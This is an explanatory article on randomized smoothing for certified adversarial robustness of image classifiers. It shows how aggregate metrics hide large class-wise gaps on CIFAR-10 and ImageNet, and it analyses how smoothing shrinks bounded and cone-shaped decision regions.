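# Class and subgroup disparities in certified robustness under randomized smoothing

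## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction and how the results are averaged

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a classifier's answer will stay the same when someone alters the input slightly. It runs an existing classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The size of the majority determines a distance within which no alteration can change that label. Researchers have developed the method mostly on photographs, and they usually report its performance as one average over a set of test images. This average doesn't show the large differences between classes of image and between groups of people, which researchers began to measure in 2020.

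Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input that make a neural network change its answer. For a photograph that the network labels correctly, an attacker can usually make a change too small for a person to see. These changes are easy to find because the attacker can use much the same gradient descent that trains the network, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences. Many early defences hardened networks against known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke most of these defences. A certified defence instead proves that no perturbation within a stated distance of the input changes the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

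### The certificate

Smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier. To classify an input x, one adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats this with fresh noise. The standard deviation of the noise is the noise level, σ. The probability that the base classifier picks a given class on a noisy copy is that class's vote share, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest vote share. Write pA for the vote share of the winning class and pB for that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input that lies closer to x than

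R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, with a share p of the curve to its left. R is the certified radius, an L2 distance calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual pixel values, which each run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one value across its full range, or 1,000 values by about 3% of the range each.

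The two-class case shows where the formula comes from. Moving the input by a perturbation δ shifts all the noisy copies by δ, and some cross into the region where the base classifier gives the other answer. The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of that region, so the guarantee must hold for the worst shape that fits the observed vote share. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from hypothesis testing, the worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The winning class then has a vote share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(pA). At σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.99 falls at worst to about 0.91 after a shift of 0.5, and to 0.63 after a shift of 1.0. A vote share of 0.80 can fall to 0.44 after a shift of 0.5, which changes the answer.

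Earlier guarantees for the same construction were looser. Lecuyer and colleagues derived one from differential privacy, a theory of how much a single record can influence a published result, and Li and colleagues derived a stronger one from information theory. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes the 2019 certificate as the first provably optimal one. It is optimal only in the sense that, for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. A particular network may be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues constructed a case in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere, yet the formula certifies a radius close to zero. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that an attack would succeed. *Should We Pay This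 Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses the 2019 certificate as the starting point for Gaussian smoothing.

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so certification has to estimate them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and then 100,000 fresh copies to estimate its vote share. They replaced pA with a lower confidence bound that is too high at most once in 1,000 runs. They also credited every remaining vote to a single rival, setting pB = 1 − pA, which shortens the formula to

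R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

If the lower bound on pA does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains and the input gets no radius. The shortcut reduces the radius only slightly when one rival class gets nearly all the other votes, which is what they usually saw, but reduces it more when those votes are spread over several classes. With shares of 0.55 and 0.25 for the top two classes and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.20 and the shortcut gives 0.06. With shares of 0.45 and 0.25, the full formula gives 0.14 and the procedure abstains. A class whose images resemble several other classes would lose more radius to the shortcut than a class with one close neighbour.

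Under the short formula, the radius also falls steeply as the winning class's share of the votes drops. At σ = 0.5, images with vote shares of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.55 have radii of about 1.16, 0.42 and 0.06. (Estimating the shares from 100,000 copies lowers each radius by less than 0.02.) If the winning class is the true one, the smoothed classifier is right on all three images, but the third has about a twentieth of the first's radius. A class whose images regularly split their votes with a rival class therefore loses most of its radius before it loses any accuracy.

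### Noise level and noise training

Certifying a larger radius requires a larger σ, because the radius is proportional to σ at a given vote share and sampling limits the vote share that can be certified. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.001^(1/100,000), or roughly 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. That is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 1.0. Drawing more copies raises this limit very slowly, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies per image. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to process 100,000 copies of a small image and 110 seconds for a large one. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still put the usual requirement at tens of thousands of noisy passes per input.

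In practice the vote share does not stay constant as σ grows, because noise destroys detail that the base classifier needs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values, and noise at σ = 0.5 moves the image by a distance of about 28, while the certified radius for an image with a 0.99 vote share is 1.16. A network trained only on clean photographs may label these noisy images poorly, because its training data contained almost nothing like them.

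The usual remedy is Gaussian noise training, which trains the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise, generally at the noise level that certification will use. The ideal objective would be the log-probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy correctly, summed over the training images. Gradient methods cannot maximise this directly because it depends on a hard choice between classes, so the network's softmax output, a smooth set of class probabilities, replaces that choice. By Jensen's inequality, the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy images is a lower bound on the resulting objective. Reducing that loss therefore tends to raise the vote share of the correct label. The sum weights all training images equally and has no term for performance on any individual class.

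When Cohen and colleagues certified at σ = 0.5, fewer images received a correct and certified label if the base classifier had been trained at a different noise level, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. But Lin and colleagues list the reliance on noise training as one of the method's practical drawbacks, since it adds computation and can lower accuracy on clean images.

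### Certificates on wrong labels

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within the certified radius, but not that it is correct, because the formula uses the winning class's vote share and not the true label. Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the base classifier labels 80% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph as "dog". The smoothed classifier returns "dog" with a certified radius of 0.42, the same radius a photograph of a dog would get with that vote share. No alteration within that radius can change the prediction to "cat". If smoothing disfavours a class, its members can receive valid certificates for the wrong label.

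Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and picks the same class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, it certifies every image with a radius of 0.34. On a test set of ten equally sized classes, it would correctly label every image in one class and none in the other nine.

Confident errors are also common in ordinary use. Cohen and colleagues ran their prediction procedure on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. It returned the correct label for 69% of the images, abstained on 1%, and returned the smoothed classifier's actual but incorrect prediction for the remaining 30%. That 30% is roughly a ceiling on the share of images with a certified wrong label, because certification requires more than half of the votes, while prediction requires only a clear lead over the runner-up. Researchers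 can give wrong answers no credit because they know the labels of their test images, but a user of a deployed classifier sees a label and a radius and can't tell from the radius whether the label is correct.

### The measures and their class-wise versions

Three measures recur in the literature. Smoothed accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, whatever their radius. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The average certified radius is the mean radius over the whole test set, counting each wrong answer as zero, and it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) adopted this average in *MACER*, a paper on training for larger radii, because the certified accuracies of two models are hard to compare when one leads at small radii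 and the other at large ones.

The certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show both the effect of the noise level and the sampling ceiling:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
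| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The radius 0 column shows smoothed accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 makes it possible to certify predictions at radius 1.0 and beyond, but lowers smoothed accuracy by 30 points.

Some studies also report the mean radius over correctly classified inputs only, which can reverse the apparent trend. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) gives both averages for CIFAR-10 classifiers at noise levels (σ) from 0.12 to 3.00. As the noise increased, the mean radius over correctly classified images rose steadily from 0.34 to 1.80. The mean over all test images peaked at 0.51, at σ = 0.5, then fell to 0.32 because more images were misclassified and counted as having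 a radius of zero.

Each measure can be computed for a single class by using only the inputs whose true label is that class. The worst-class certified accuracy is the lowest certified accuracy of any class, and the class gap is the difference between the best and worst classes on a given measure. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, compute the class errors from a confusion matrix, a table of how often members of each true class receive each label. They set the diagonal to zero and give each true class a column, so each column's sum is that class's error rate and the largest sum is the worst-class error. This matrix describes smoothed accuracy but not radii.

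Classes can differ on one measure and not on another. Suppose that at σ = 0.5, the correct label's vote share is 0.99 for every image in one class and 0.55 for every image in another. Smoothed accuracy is 100% for both classes, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 100% for the first and 0% for the second.

### What the average can hide

The usual figures pool all classes. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a newer type of network, still computes certified accuracy as a single mean over all test samples. The relation between such a mean and the class values is simple. Each test input contributes one number, which is 1 or 0 for the accuracies and a distance for the average radius. Adding these numbers up class by class does not change the total, so if class k supplies n_k of the n test inputs and has the value m_k, the aggregate is

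M = (n_1/n)m_1 + (n_2/n)m_2 + … + (n_K/n)m_K.

The aggregate is thus the mean of the class values, weighted by each class's share of the test set. The same holds for subgroups, which are groups of inputs that share an attribute other than the label, such as race, sex or age, provided each input belongs to exactly one subgroup. A small group has a small weight even if its results are poor.

Very different class accuracies can produce the same aggregate. For example, if ten equally large classes each have a certified accuracy of 60%, the aggregate is 60%. If nine have 65% and the tenth has 15%, the aggregate is still 60%, but the gap between the best and worst classes is 50 points. With K equally large classes, the worst class is guaranteed to have a certified accuracy above zero only if the aggregate exceeds 1 − 1/K. For ten classes that threshold is 90%, higher than any figure in the table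 above, so every one of those aggregates is arithmetically possible even with one class at zero.

The average becomes even less sensitive to each class as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 equally sized classes, a drop to zero in one class lowers the average by at most 0.1 percentage point. If 50 classes fell from 57% to zero, the average would fall by less than 3 points, about the effect a change in training settings might have. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so at least half of the 1,000 classes had no image in the evaluation. Class-wise figures could not be computed for those classes and would be very noisy for the rest.

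The mean radius over correct answers is a worse measure for this purpose because it weights each class by its number of correct answers. For example, one of two equally sized classes might have 90% correct answers with a mean radius of 0.8 on those answers, and the other 10% with a mean radius of 0.2. The average radius would be 0.37 over all inputs, counting wrong answers as zero, and 0.74 over correct answers. If the second class fell to zero correct answers, the average over correct answers would rise to 0.80.

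Even when errors count as zero, a classifier that always gets one class wrong can have a higher average radius than one that makes no errors. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach any average radius, given enough noisy copies. They compare it, for two equal classes at σ = 1, with a classifier that gives the correct label a vote share of 0.9 on every input. With 50 copies per input, the constant classifier scores 0.565 and the other 0.544. With 100 copies the order reverses, at 0.750 against 0.756, and from 200 copies onwards the constant classifier stays ahead. At the usual 100,000 copies, the scores would be about 1.9 and 1.3. Certified accuracy has the same weakness at large radii. At r = 1.5, the constant classifier scores 50% and the other 0%.

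This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising one input's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the average radius as raising another's from 0 to 0.76. Training methods have moved toward raising vote shares that are already high. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, plain Gaussian noise training reached an average radius of 0.562 and a smoothed accuracy of 68.7%. CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest average radius, increased the radius by a third, to 0.757, but its smoothed accuracy was only 62.3%. Of the ten papers in their survey that claimed the best results to date with their own models, seven based the claim on the average radius alone.

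Sun and colleagues sorted inputs by how hard they were for the base classifier and did not break the losses down by class, so their results do not establish that the neglected images cluster in particular classes. They recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares over the test set as a replacement that holds up under different sampling budgets. That would show how many inputs have little or no protection. But the distribution still combines all the classes, weighted by their frequency, so a reader could identify the worst class only if the vote shares were published with the true labels.

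## The first class-by-class measurements, 2020

Mohapatra and colleagues posted the first public breakdown of smoothing results by class in 2020. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at seven noise levels, smoothed each network at the level used to train it, and computed accuracy separately for each class. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in all ten classes, so a shortage of examples cannot explain a class's poor result.

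### Noise-trained classifiers on CIFAR-10

| Noise level | Worst class | Best class | Class gap (points) | All classes | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| σ = 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| σ = 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 | 64% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| σ = 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 | 47% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
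| σ = 1.50 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 51.4 | 35% | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| σ = 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 47.8 | 27% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| σ = 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 39.8 | 18% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

Dividing the mean radius over all images by the mean over correctly classified images gives the accuracy over all classes, because wrong answers add nothing to the total radius. At the four noise levels that Cohen and colleagues also tested, the accuracies calculated this way are within about two percentage points of theirs.

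The percentages are smoothed accuracies, not certified accuracies at a radius. Mohapatra and colleagues averaged the radii over all classes, so their results do not show how large the radii were for any one class. But certified accuracy cannot exceed smoothed accuracy, so at σ = 1.00 worst-class certified accuracy is at most 20.8% at any radius.

The class gap doubles between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00 and then narrows, but the worst class does not catch up. By then it has almost no accuracy left to lose, while the best class keeps falling. The ratio between them keeps growing. The best class is 1.4 times as accurate as the worst at σ = 0.12, 3.5 times at σ = 1.00 and about 34 times at σ = 3.00. (The last ratio is rough, since the 1.2% has a standard deviation of 0.8 points.)

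The average radius does not reflect this at commonly used noise levels. Between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, the worst class loses half its accuracy, while the mean radius over all images barely changes and the mean over correctly classified images rises by a third. This is a further reason to drop the average radius from evaluations, which Sun and colleagues later argued for on other grounds.

Mohapatra and colleagues report accuracy for named classes at two of the noise levels. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles correctly. At σ = 1.00, it labelled 22% of cats and 68% of ships correctly. The ship figure is almost five points below the average for the best class at that level, so accuracy may have been higher on another class.

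### Smoothing without noise training

The results above combine the effects of noise training and smoothing. To isolate the effect of smoothing, Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed pretrained networks released by Cohen and colleagues that had been trained without noise. They sorted the classes by accuracy and published five points of the distribution. On CIFAR-10, the 25th and 75th percentiles are the classes with the third-lowest and eighth-lowest accuracy.

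| Dataset and noise level | Lowest class | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no noise | 78% | 88% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0% | 8% | 15% | 24% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| ImageNet, no noise | 14% | 66% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.12 | 0% | 36% | 52% | 66% | 96% |
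| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 82% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

These are smoothed accuracies too. At σ = 0.50, more than three quarters of the classes in both datasets have zero accuracy. ImageNet accuracy holds up better at the lower noise levels, probably because the images are larger and independent pixel noise partly averages out over a larger object. ImageNet's extremes call for some caution because its standard validation set has only 50 images per class. A single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and the lowest of 1,000 such figures will be low partly by chance.

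The 98% on CIFAR-10 is higher than any class scored without noise, but a classifier that gives every image the same label would score 100% on one class, so the figure doesn't show that smoothing suits the class that scored 98%. Mohapatra and colleagues do not say which class it was. At least eight classes scored zero, so overall accuracy is between about 10% and 20%, while a classifier that always gives the same label would score 10%. If nearly every image receives the favoured label, that label is wrong about nine times in ten.

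Percentiles of zero alone do not prove such a collapse, because a network that called all cats dogs and all dogs cats would also score zero on both classes. A confusion matrix would distinguish the two cases.

The networks in this test were trained without noise, and no one recommends using smoothing that way. Cohen and colleagues presented it as a way to make a classifier certifiably robust if it already performs well under Gaussian noise, and these networks do not. The test still shows that large class differences can arise without noise training. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute them to a geometric effect, in which smoothing shrinks the decision regions of some classes. A simpler possible explanation is that the base classifier gives most noisy images the same few labels before any vote takes place.

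### Why noisy images end up with a few labels

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) provides direct evidence for that explanation. The study compared how people and three networks trained on ordinary photographs classified degraded photographs from 16 everyday ImageNet categories. It used entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread, which is four bits if all 16 answers are equally common and zero if only one occurs. As the images got worse, people continued to use all the categories about equally, while all three networks concentrated on a few. Under strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, classified almost every image as "bottle".

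An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), reports results for three networks under noise that shifted each pixel by up to 0.35 in either direction. AlexNet classified 92% of the images as "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 classified 63% as "dog". The most frequent label varied with the network and the type of distortion, and it did not simply reflect how common each category was in the training data.

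This noise was uniform rather than Gaussian. Its standard deviation was about 0.20, within the range used for smoothing, but Geirhos and colleagues had first cut the images' contrast to 30%, which makes the noise stronger relative to the picture. With weaker noise that shifted pixel values by up to 0.1, people were still right 75% of the time, while the networks were right between 19% and 44% of the time.

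Smoothing then makes the bias more extreme because it takes a majority vote. Suppose the base classifier labels 60% of the noisy copies of each cat photograph "frog" and 40% "cat". Its accuracy on noisy cat photographs is 40%, but the smoothed classifier returns "frog" for every cat, so its accuracy on the class is zero. This may be why so many classes in the table have exactly zero accuracy.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer a possible reason for the bias. Across eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they found that predictions often approach a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For ten equally common classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, that guess is a probability of 10% for each class.

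A network that spreads its probabilities almost evenly can still answer "bottle" every time, because the vote counts only the top label. If the network gives one class 11% and each of the others slightly under 10%, that class gets the vote. If the same class leads on every noisy copy, its vote share is 1 and the image gets the largest radius that sampling allows. Small differences between the outputs would then decide the favoured label, which would fit the way this label varies from network to network. Testing this on the smoothed CIFAR-10 networks would require their softmax outputs, which cannot be worked out from class accuracies.

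Noise training prevents most of the collapse. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on distorted images. The networks reached more than 70% accuracy on images with uniform noise when their training had included that noise. When they were trained on a mixture of other distortions instead, accuracy was between 11% and 14%, not far above the 6% expected from guessing. The two CIFAR-10 experiments differ in the same way at σ = 0.50, where the worst class scores 42.4% with noise training and at least eight classes score zero without it.

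The classes still drift far apart in noise-trained networks as σ grows, so something else must be at work there. One candidate comes from Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They proved that a very wide, fully connected network trained on almost pure noise sorts images by their resemblance to the average image of each class. Leaving aside a random term and constants common to all classes, the score of class i for an image x is proportional to

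Σ x_k (m_ik − m_k),

where x_k is the value of pixel k, m_ik its average over the training images of class i, and m_k its average over all training images. A class whose average image is close to the overall average therefore gets a score near zero for every input. With equal class sizes, the scores add up to zero, so some other class nearly always scores higher and the network hardly ever predicts the first one.

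Cats photographed in many poses and against many backgrounds could be such a class, and ships on blue water could be the opposite. This is still a conjecture, because Tahmassebpur and colleagues did not test their rule on colour photographs. They tested it on small greyscale images of digits, handwritten characters and clothes, where it closely matched the behaviour of heavily corrupted networks.

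### The same classes under adversarial training

Cats also do badly under a different defence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, studied adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered to cause errors. Their attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. They report these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Class | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, attacked images |
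|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to the same dataset, aiming to certify against L2 perturbations of size 0.5. They computed each class's certified error, which is one minus its certified accuracy, at several perturbation sizes. These errors measure certified robustness by class, which Mohapatra and colleagues did not report. Cats and dogs again had high errors, with and without a perturbation, and cars and ships had relatively low ones. Xu and colleagues plotted the values but discussed only their order, so the size of the gaps is mostly unclear. Training methods began to target exact worst-class certified figures in 2025.

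The two defences work very differently, so their shared ordering is more likely to come from the images and labels than from Gaussian voting. Ordinary training already produces much the same order. Across all ten classes, its clean errors have a rank correlation of 0.94 with the clean errors after adversarial training and 0.93 with the errors under attack, where 1 would mean an identical order. People have trouble with some of the same animals. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, observers who saw undistorted colour photographs for a fifth of a second recognised 78% of the cats and mistook another 12% for dogs.

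Xu and colleagues call the class differences under ordinary training negligible, but the cat error is six times the car error. Adversarial training roughly triples the average error, multiplying the cat error by 3.1 and the car error by 3.4. A defence that tripled every error would widen the gap between those two classes by about as much. Class errors under smoothing depend similarly on overall accuracy. At σ = 0.12, the errors of 33% on cats and 8% on cars are close to those of the adversarially trained network on clean images, but at σ = 1.00 the cat error is 78%.

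Xu and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with a model of two Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other. They prove that the best linear boundary against an attacker lies nearer to the spread-out class than the best ordinary boundary does. In this model, adversarial training therefore raises the error of the spread-out class, which is the harder one, and lowers that of the easier class. A general loss of accuracy could not do this. But in CIFAR-10 the error of every class rose, and they had to add a second type of feature to the model to account for that. The proof also concerns attacks on linear classifiers, so applying it to smoothing would require further argument.

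The shared ordering does not show what in the data causes the disparity. Cats may be hard to classify because they resemble dogs, because they vary a lot, or because 32 by 32 pixels show too little of them, and any of these would put them near the bottom under either defence. Both defences were also tested on the same dataset. Xu and colleagues repeated the adversarial training on photographs of house numbers, where the digits 3 and 8 had the highest clean errors both before and after, but they did not smooth those classifiers. An experiment with the complete smoothing procedure also cannot separate the effect of noise training from that of the vote.

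The ordering may not hold for networks trained without noise. Their accuracy on a class depends heavily on which label they default to on noisy inputs, and that label need not be an easy class. VGG-16, for example, tended to predict "dog" under noise.

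## Why smoothing shrinks the regions of some classes

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the gaps between classes to the shapes of their decision regions. A class's decision region is the set of inputs that the base classifier assigns to that class, and an input's vote share for the class is the fraction of its noisy copies that fall in that region. If the region is compact or narrow, most noisy copies of an input near its edge fall outside it, and the smoothed classifier assigns the input to a neighbouring class.

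A region's shape can matter more than the distance to its nearest boundary. Noise at σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28. If the only boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1 from the image, a noisy copy crosses it only when the noise component pointing straight at the boundary exceeds 1, or two standard deviations. The vote share is then 0.977 and the certified radius is exactly 1. If the region is instead a ball of radius 1 around the image, almost every noisy copy lands outside it, so the vote share is close to zero.

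### Curved and flat boundaries

With two classes, smoothing works like blurring a black-and-white map of the two regions and then redrawing the border where the grey is exactly half. Merriman, Bence and Osher introduced this procedure in 1992 to simulate surfaces that move according to their curvature, and Fuchs and Laux (2022), in *Strong convergence of the thresholding scheme for the mean curvature flow*, analyse when the simulation converges. For small σ, the border moves towards the side it curves around by about

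(σ²/2)(κ_1 + κ_2 + … + κ_(d−1)),

where d is the number of input dimensions and the κ are the curvatures of the border along its d − 1 perpendicular directions. A region that bulges outwards everywhere therefore loses ground on all sides. A flat border stays put, and so does a saddle whose curvatures cancel, as *Local Morphometry of Closed, Implicit Surfaces* (2021) points out for blurred binary images.

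For a CIFAR-10 image, the sum has 3,071 terms, so even very slight curvature adds up. At σ = 0.5, smoothing moves a border by 0.38 if the border curves in every direction like a sphere of radius 1,000, which is 18 times the diagonal of the cube containing all valid images. This shift is almost as large as the certified radius of an image with a vote share of 0.80.

### Bounded regions

Mohapatra and colleagues call a region bounded if it fits inside a ball of finite radius. The region shrinks if smoothing makes the smallest ball that encloses it smaller. Enlarging a region can only raise its vote shares, so after smoothing a region cannot keep any point that its enclosing ball would lose. It is therefore enough to work out how smoothing changes a ball.

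Take an input at the centre of a ball of radius R. The squared length of the noise is σ² times the sum of d squared standard normal variables, and that sum has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. The vote share at the centre is thus the probability

P(χ²_d ≤ R²/σ²).

No other point has a higher vote share, so with two classes the region vanishes when this probability falls to one half. The median of the distribution is close to d − 2/3, which puts the vanishing noise level near R/√d in high dimensions. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove a simple sufficient condition: the region has vanished if σ exceeds R√c/√d, where c is the number of classes. For two classes and R = 1 the values are:

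| Dimensions | Vanishing noise level | Sufficient bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.018 | 0.026 |

The bound falls with dimension at the right rate, but in high dimensions it is too large by a factor of about √c. This is because Mohapatra and colleagues count an input as belonging to the region while the class's vote share there is at least 1/c, the lowest share with which a class can come first among c classes. For ten classes and 3,072 dimensions, their bound on σ is 0.057, but the vote share at the centre drops below one half at σ = 0.0180 and below one tenth at σ = 0.0183.

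The two levels nearly coincide because the length of the noise hardly varies in so many dimensions. Almost every noisy copy lies close to σ√d from the input, so as σ grows, nearly all copies stay inside the ball until σ√d reaches R, and soon afterwards nearly all are outside. Certificates need more than half of the votes, so they disappear shortly before predictions do.

The 1/c rule also explains why the general theorem guarantees shrinkage only above a certain noise level. When σ is small, the class inside a ball gets slightly under half the votes at an input on the ball's edge. That share loses if there are only two classes, so the ball shrinks at every noise level, but with ten classes it could win if several other classes split the remaining votes.

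### The certified radius at the centre

Mohapatra and colleagues found that the certified radius at the centre first grows with σ and then falls to zero. A ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions shows both phases:

| Noise level | Vote share at the centre | Reach of the smoothed region | Radius from exact vote share | Radius from 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.05 | almost 1 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
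| σ = 0.10 | 0.99997 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| σ = 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| σ = 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At low noise, the certified radius grows with σ only because finite sampling caps it at about 3.8σ, and this cap rises faster than the region shrinks. If the vote share were known exactly, the radius would start at the full distance to the boundary and only fall as σ grew.

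The certificate also underestimates the extent of the smoothed region, because it must hold even for a flat boundary, while the real boundary is curved. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that, for uniform noise and cone-shaped boundaries, this underestimate grows with curvature. The certificate can fail completely in high dimensions when the boundary is sharply curved, even for an input whose smoothed label is almost perfectly safe. A difference in certified radius between two classes may therefore partly come from how much the certificate underestimates each class's region.

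Mohapatra and colleagues use the rise and fall at the centre to explain why the average radius on CIFAR-10 peaks between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00. This can only be part of the explanation, because the mean radius over correctly classified images kept rising up to σ = 3.00. An input in a ball that is about to vanish has a radius close to zero, so the images that were still classified correctly must mostly have been in regions of a different kind.

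### Semi-bounded regions

A semi-bounded region extends to infinity but lies entirely on one side of some flat boundary. A cone is the standard example. The space outside a ball is neither bounded nor semi-bounded, because it extends to infinity on every side. A semi-bounded region shrinks in a given direction if its furthest point in that direction moves back.

Smoothing can't eliminate a cone-shaped region, because for any σ the cone is wider than the noise far enough from its tip. But smoothing does move the tip back, and Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the distance is proportional to σ. A cone looks the same at every scale, so doubling σ has the same effect as doubling the scale of the whole picture, and the tip moves back twice as far.

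They also give a minimum rate at which the tip recedes as σ grows. For ten classes, 3,072 dimensions and a cone whose sides make a 45-degree angle with its axis, the tip recedes by at least 8.6σ, or 4.3 at σ = 0.5. A rough calculation gives a much larger distance. Noise moves an input sideways by about 55σ, so an input on the axis keeps most of its votes only where the cone extends at least that far on each side. In this cone, that is 55σ behind the tip, or about 28 at σ = 0.5.

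With more than two classes, the proof requires the region to fit inside a sufficiently narrow cone. If θ is the angle between the axis and the side, the condition is

tan θ < √((d − 1)/(2c log(c − 1))).

This gives 83.2 degrees for CIFAR-10, 76.7 for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), and 75.2 for ImageNet. A cone of 83 degrees is extremely narrow in 3,072 dimensions, although on paper it looks like half of the plane. Almost all directions in that space are nearly perpendicular to the cone's axis, and only about 2 in 100 billion fall within 83 degrees of it. A class that covered a tenth of all directions from the tip would need a cone of 88.7 degrees, which is wider than the theorem covers.

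With two classes the logarithm is zero and any angle below 90 degrees will do. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that every semi-bounded region except a half-space, the whole of one side of a flat boundary, then shrinks. The underlying reason is simple. From a point on its flat boundary, a half-space catches exactly half of the noise, so a region that fills only part of the half-space catches less than half and loses the point. (The loss can become arbitrarily small far from the missing part, so the furthest extent of a region such as a half-space with a hole need not move.)

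Narrow cones also get smaller certificates relative to their size. In 25 dimensions, Mohapatra and colleagues computed the certified radius of an input on the axis and divided it by the input's distance to the side of the cone. At the best noise level, the ratio was 0.84 for an 80-degree cone and 0.49 for a 10-degree cone.

### Do trained networks have such regions?

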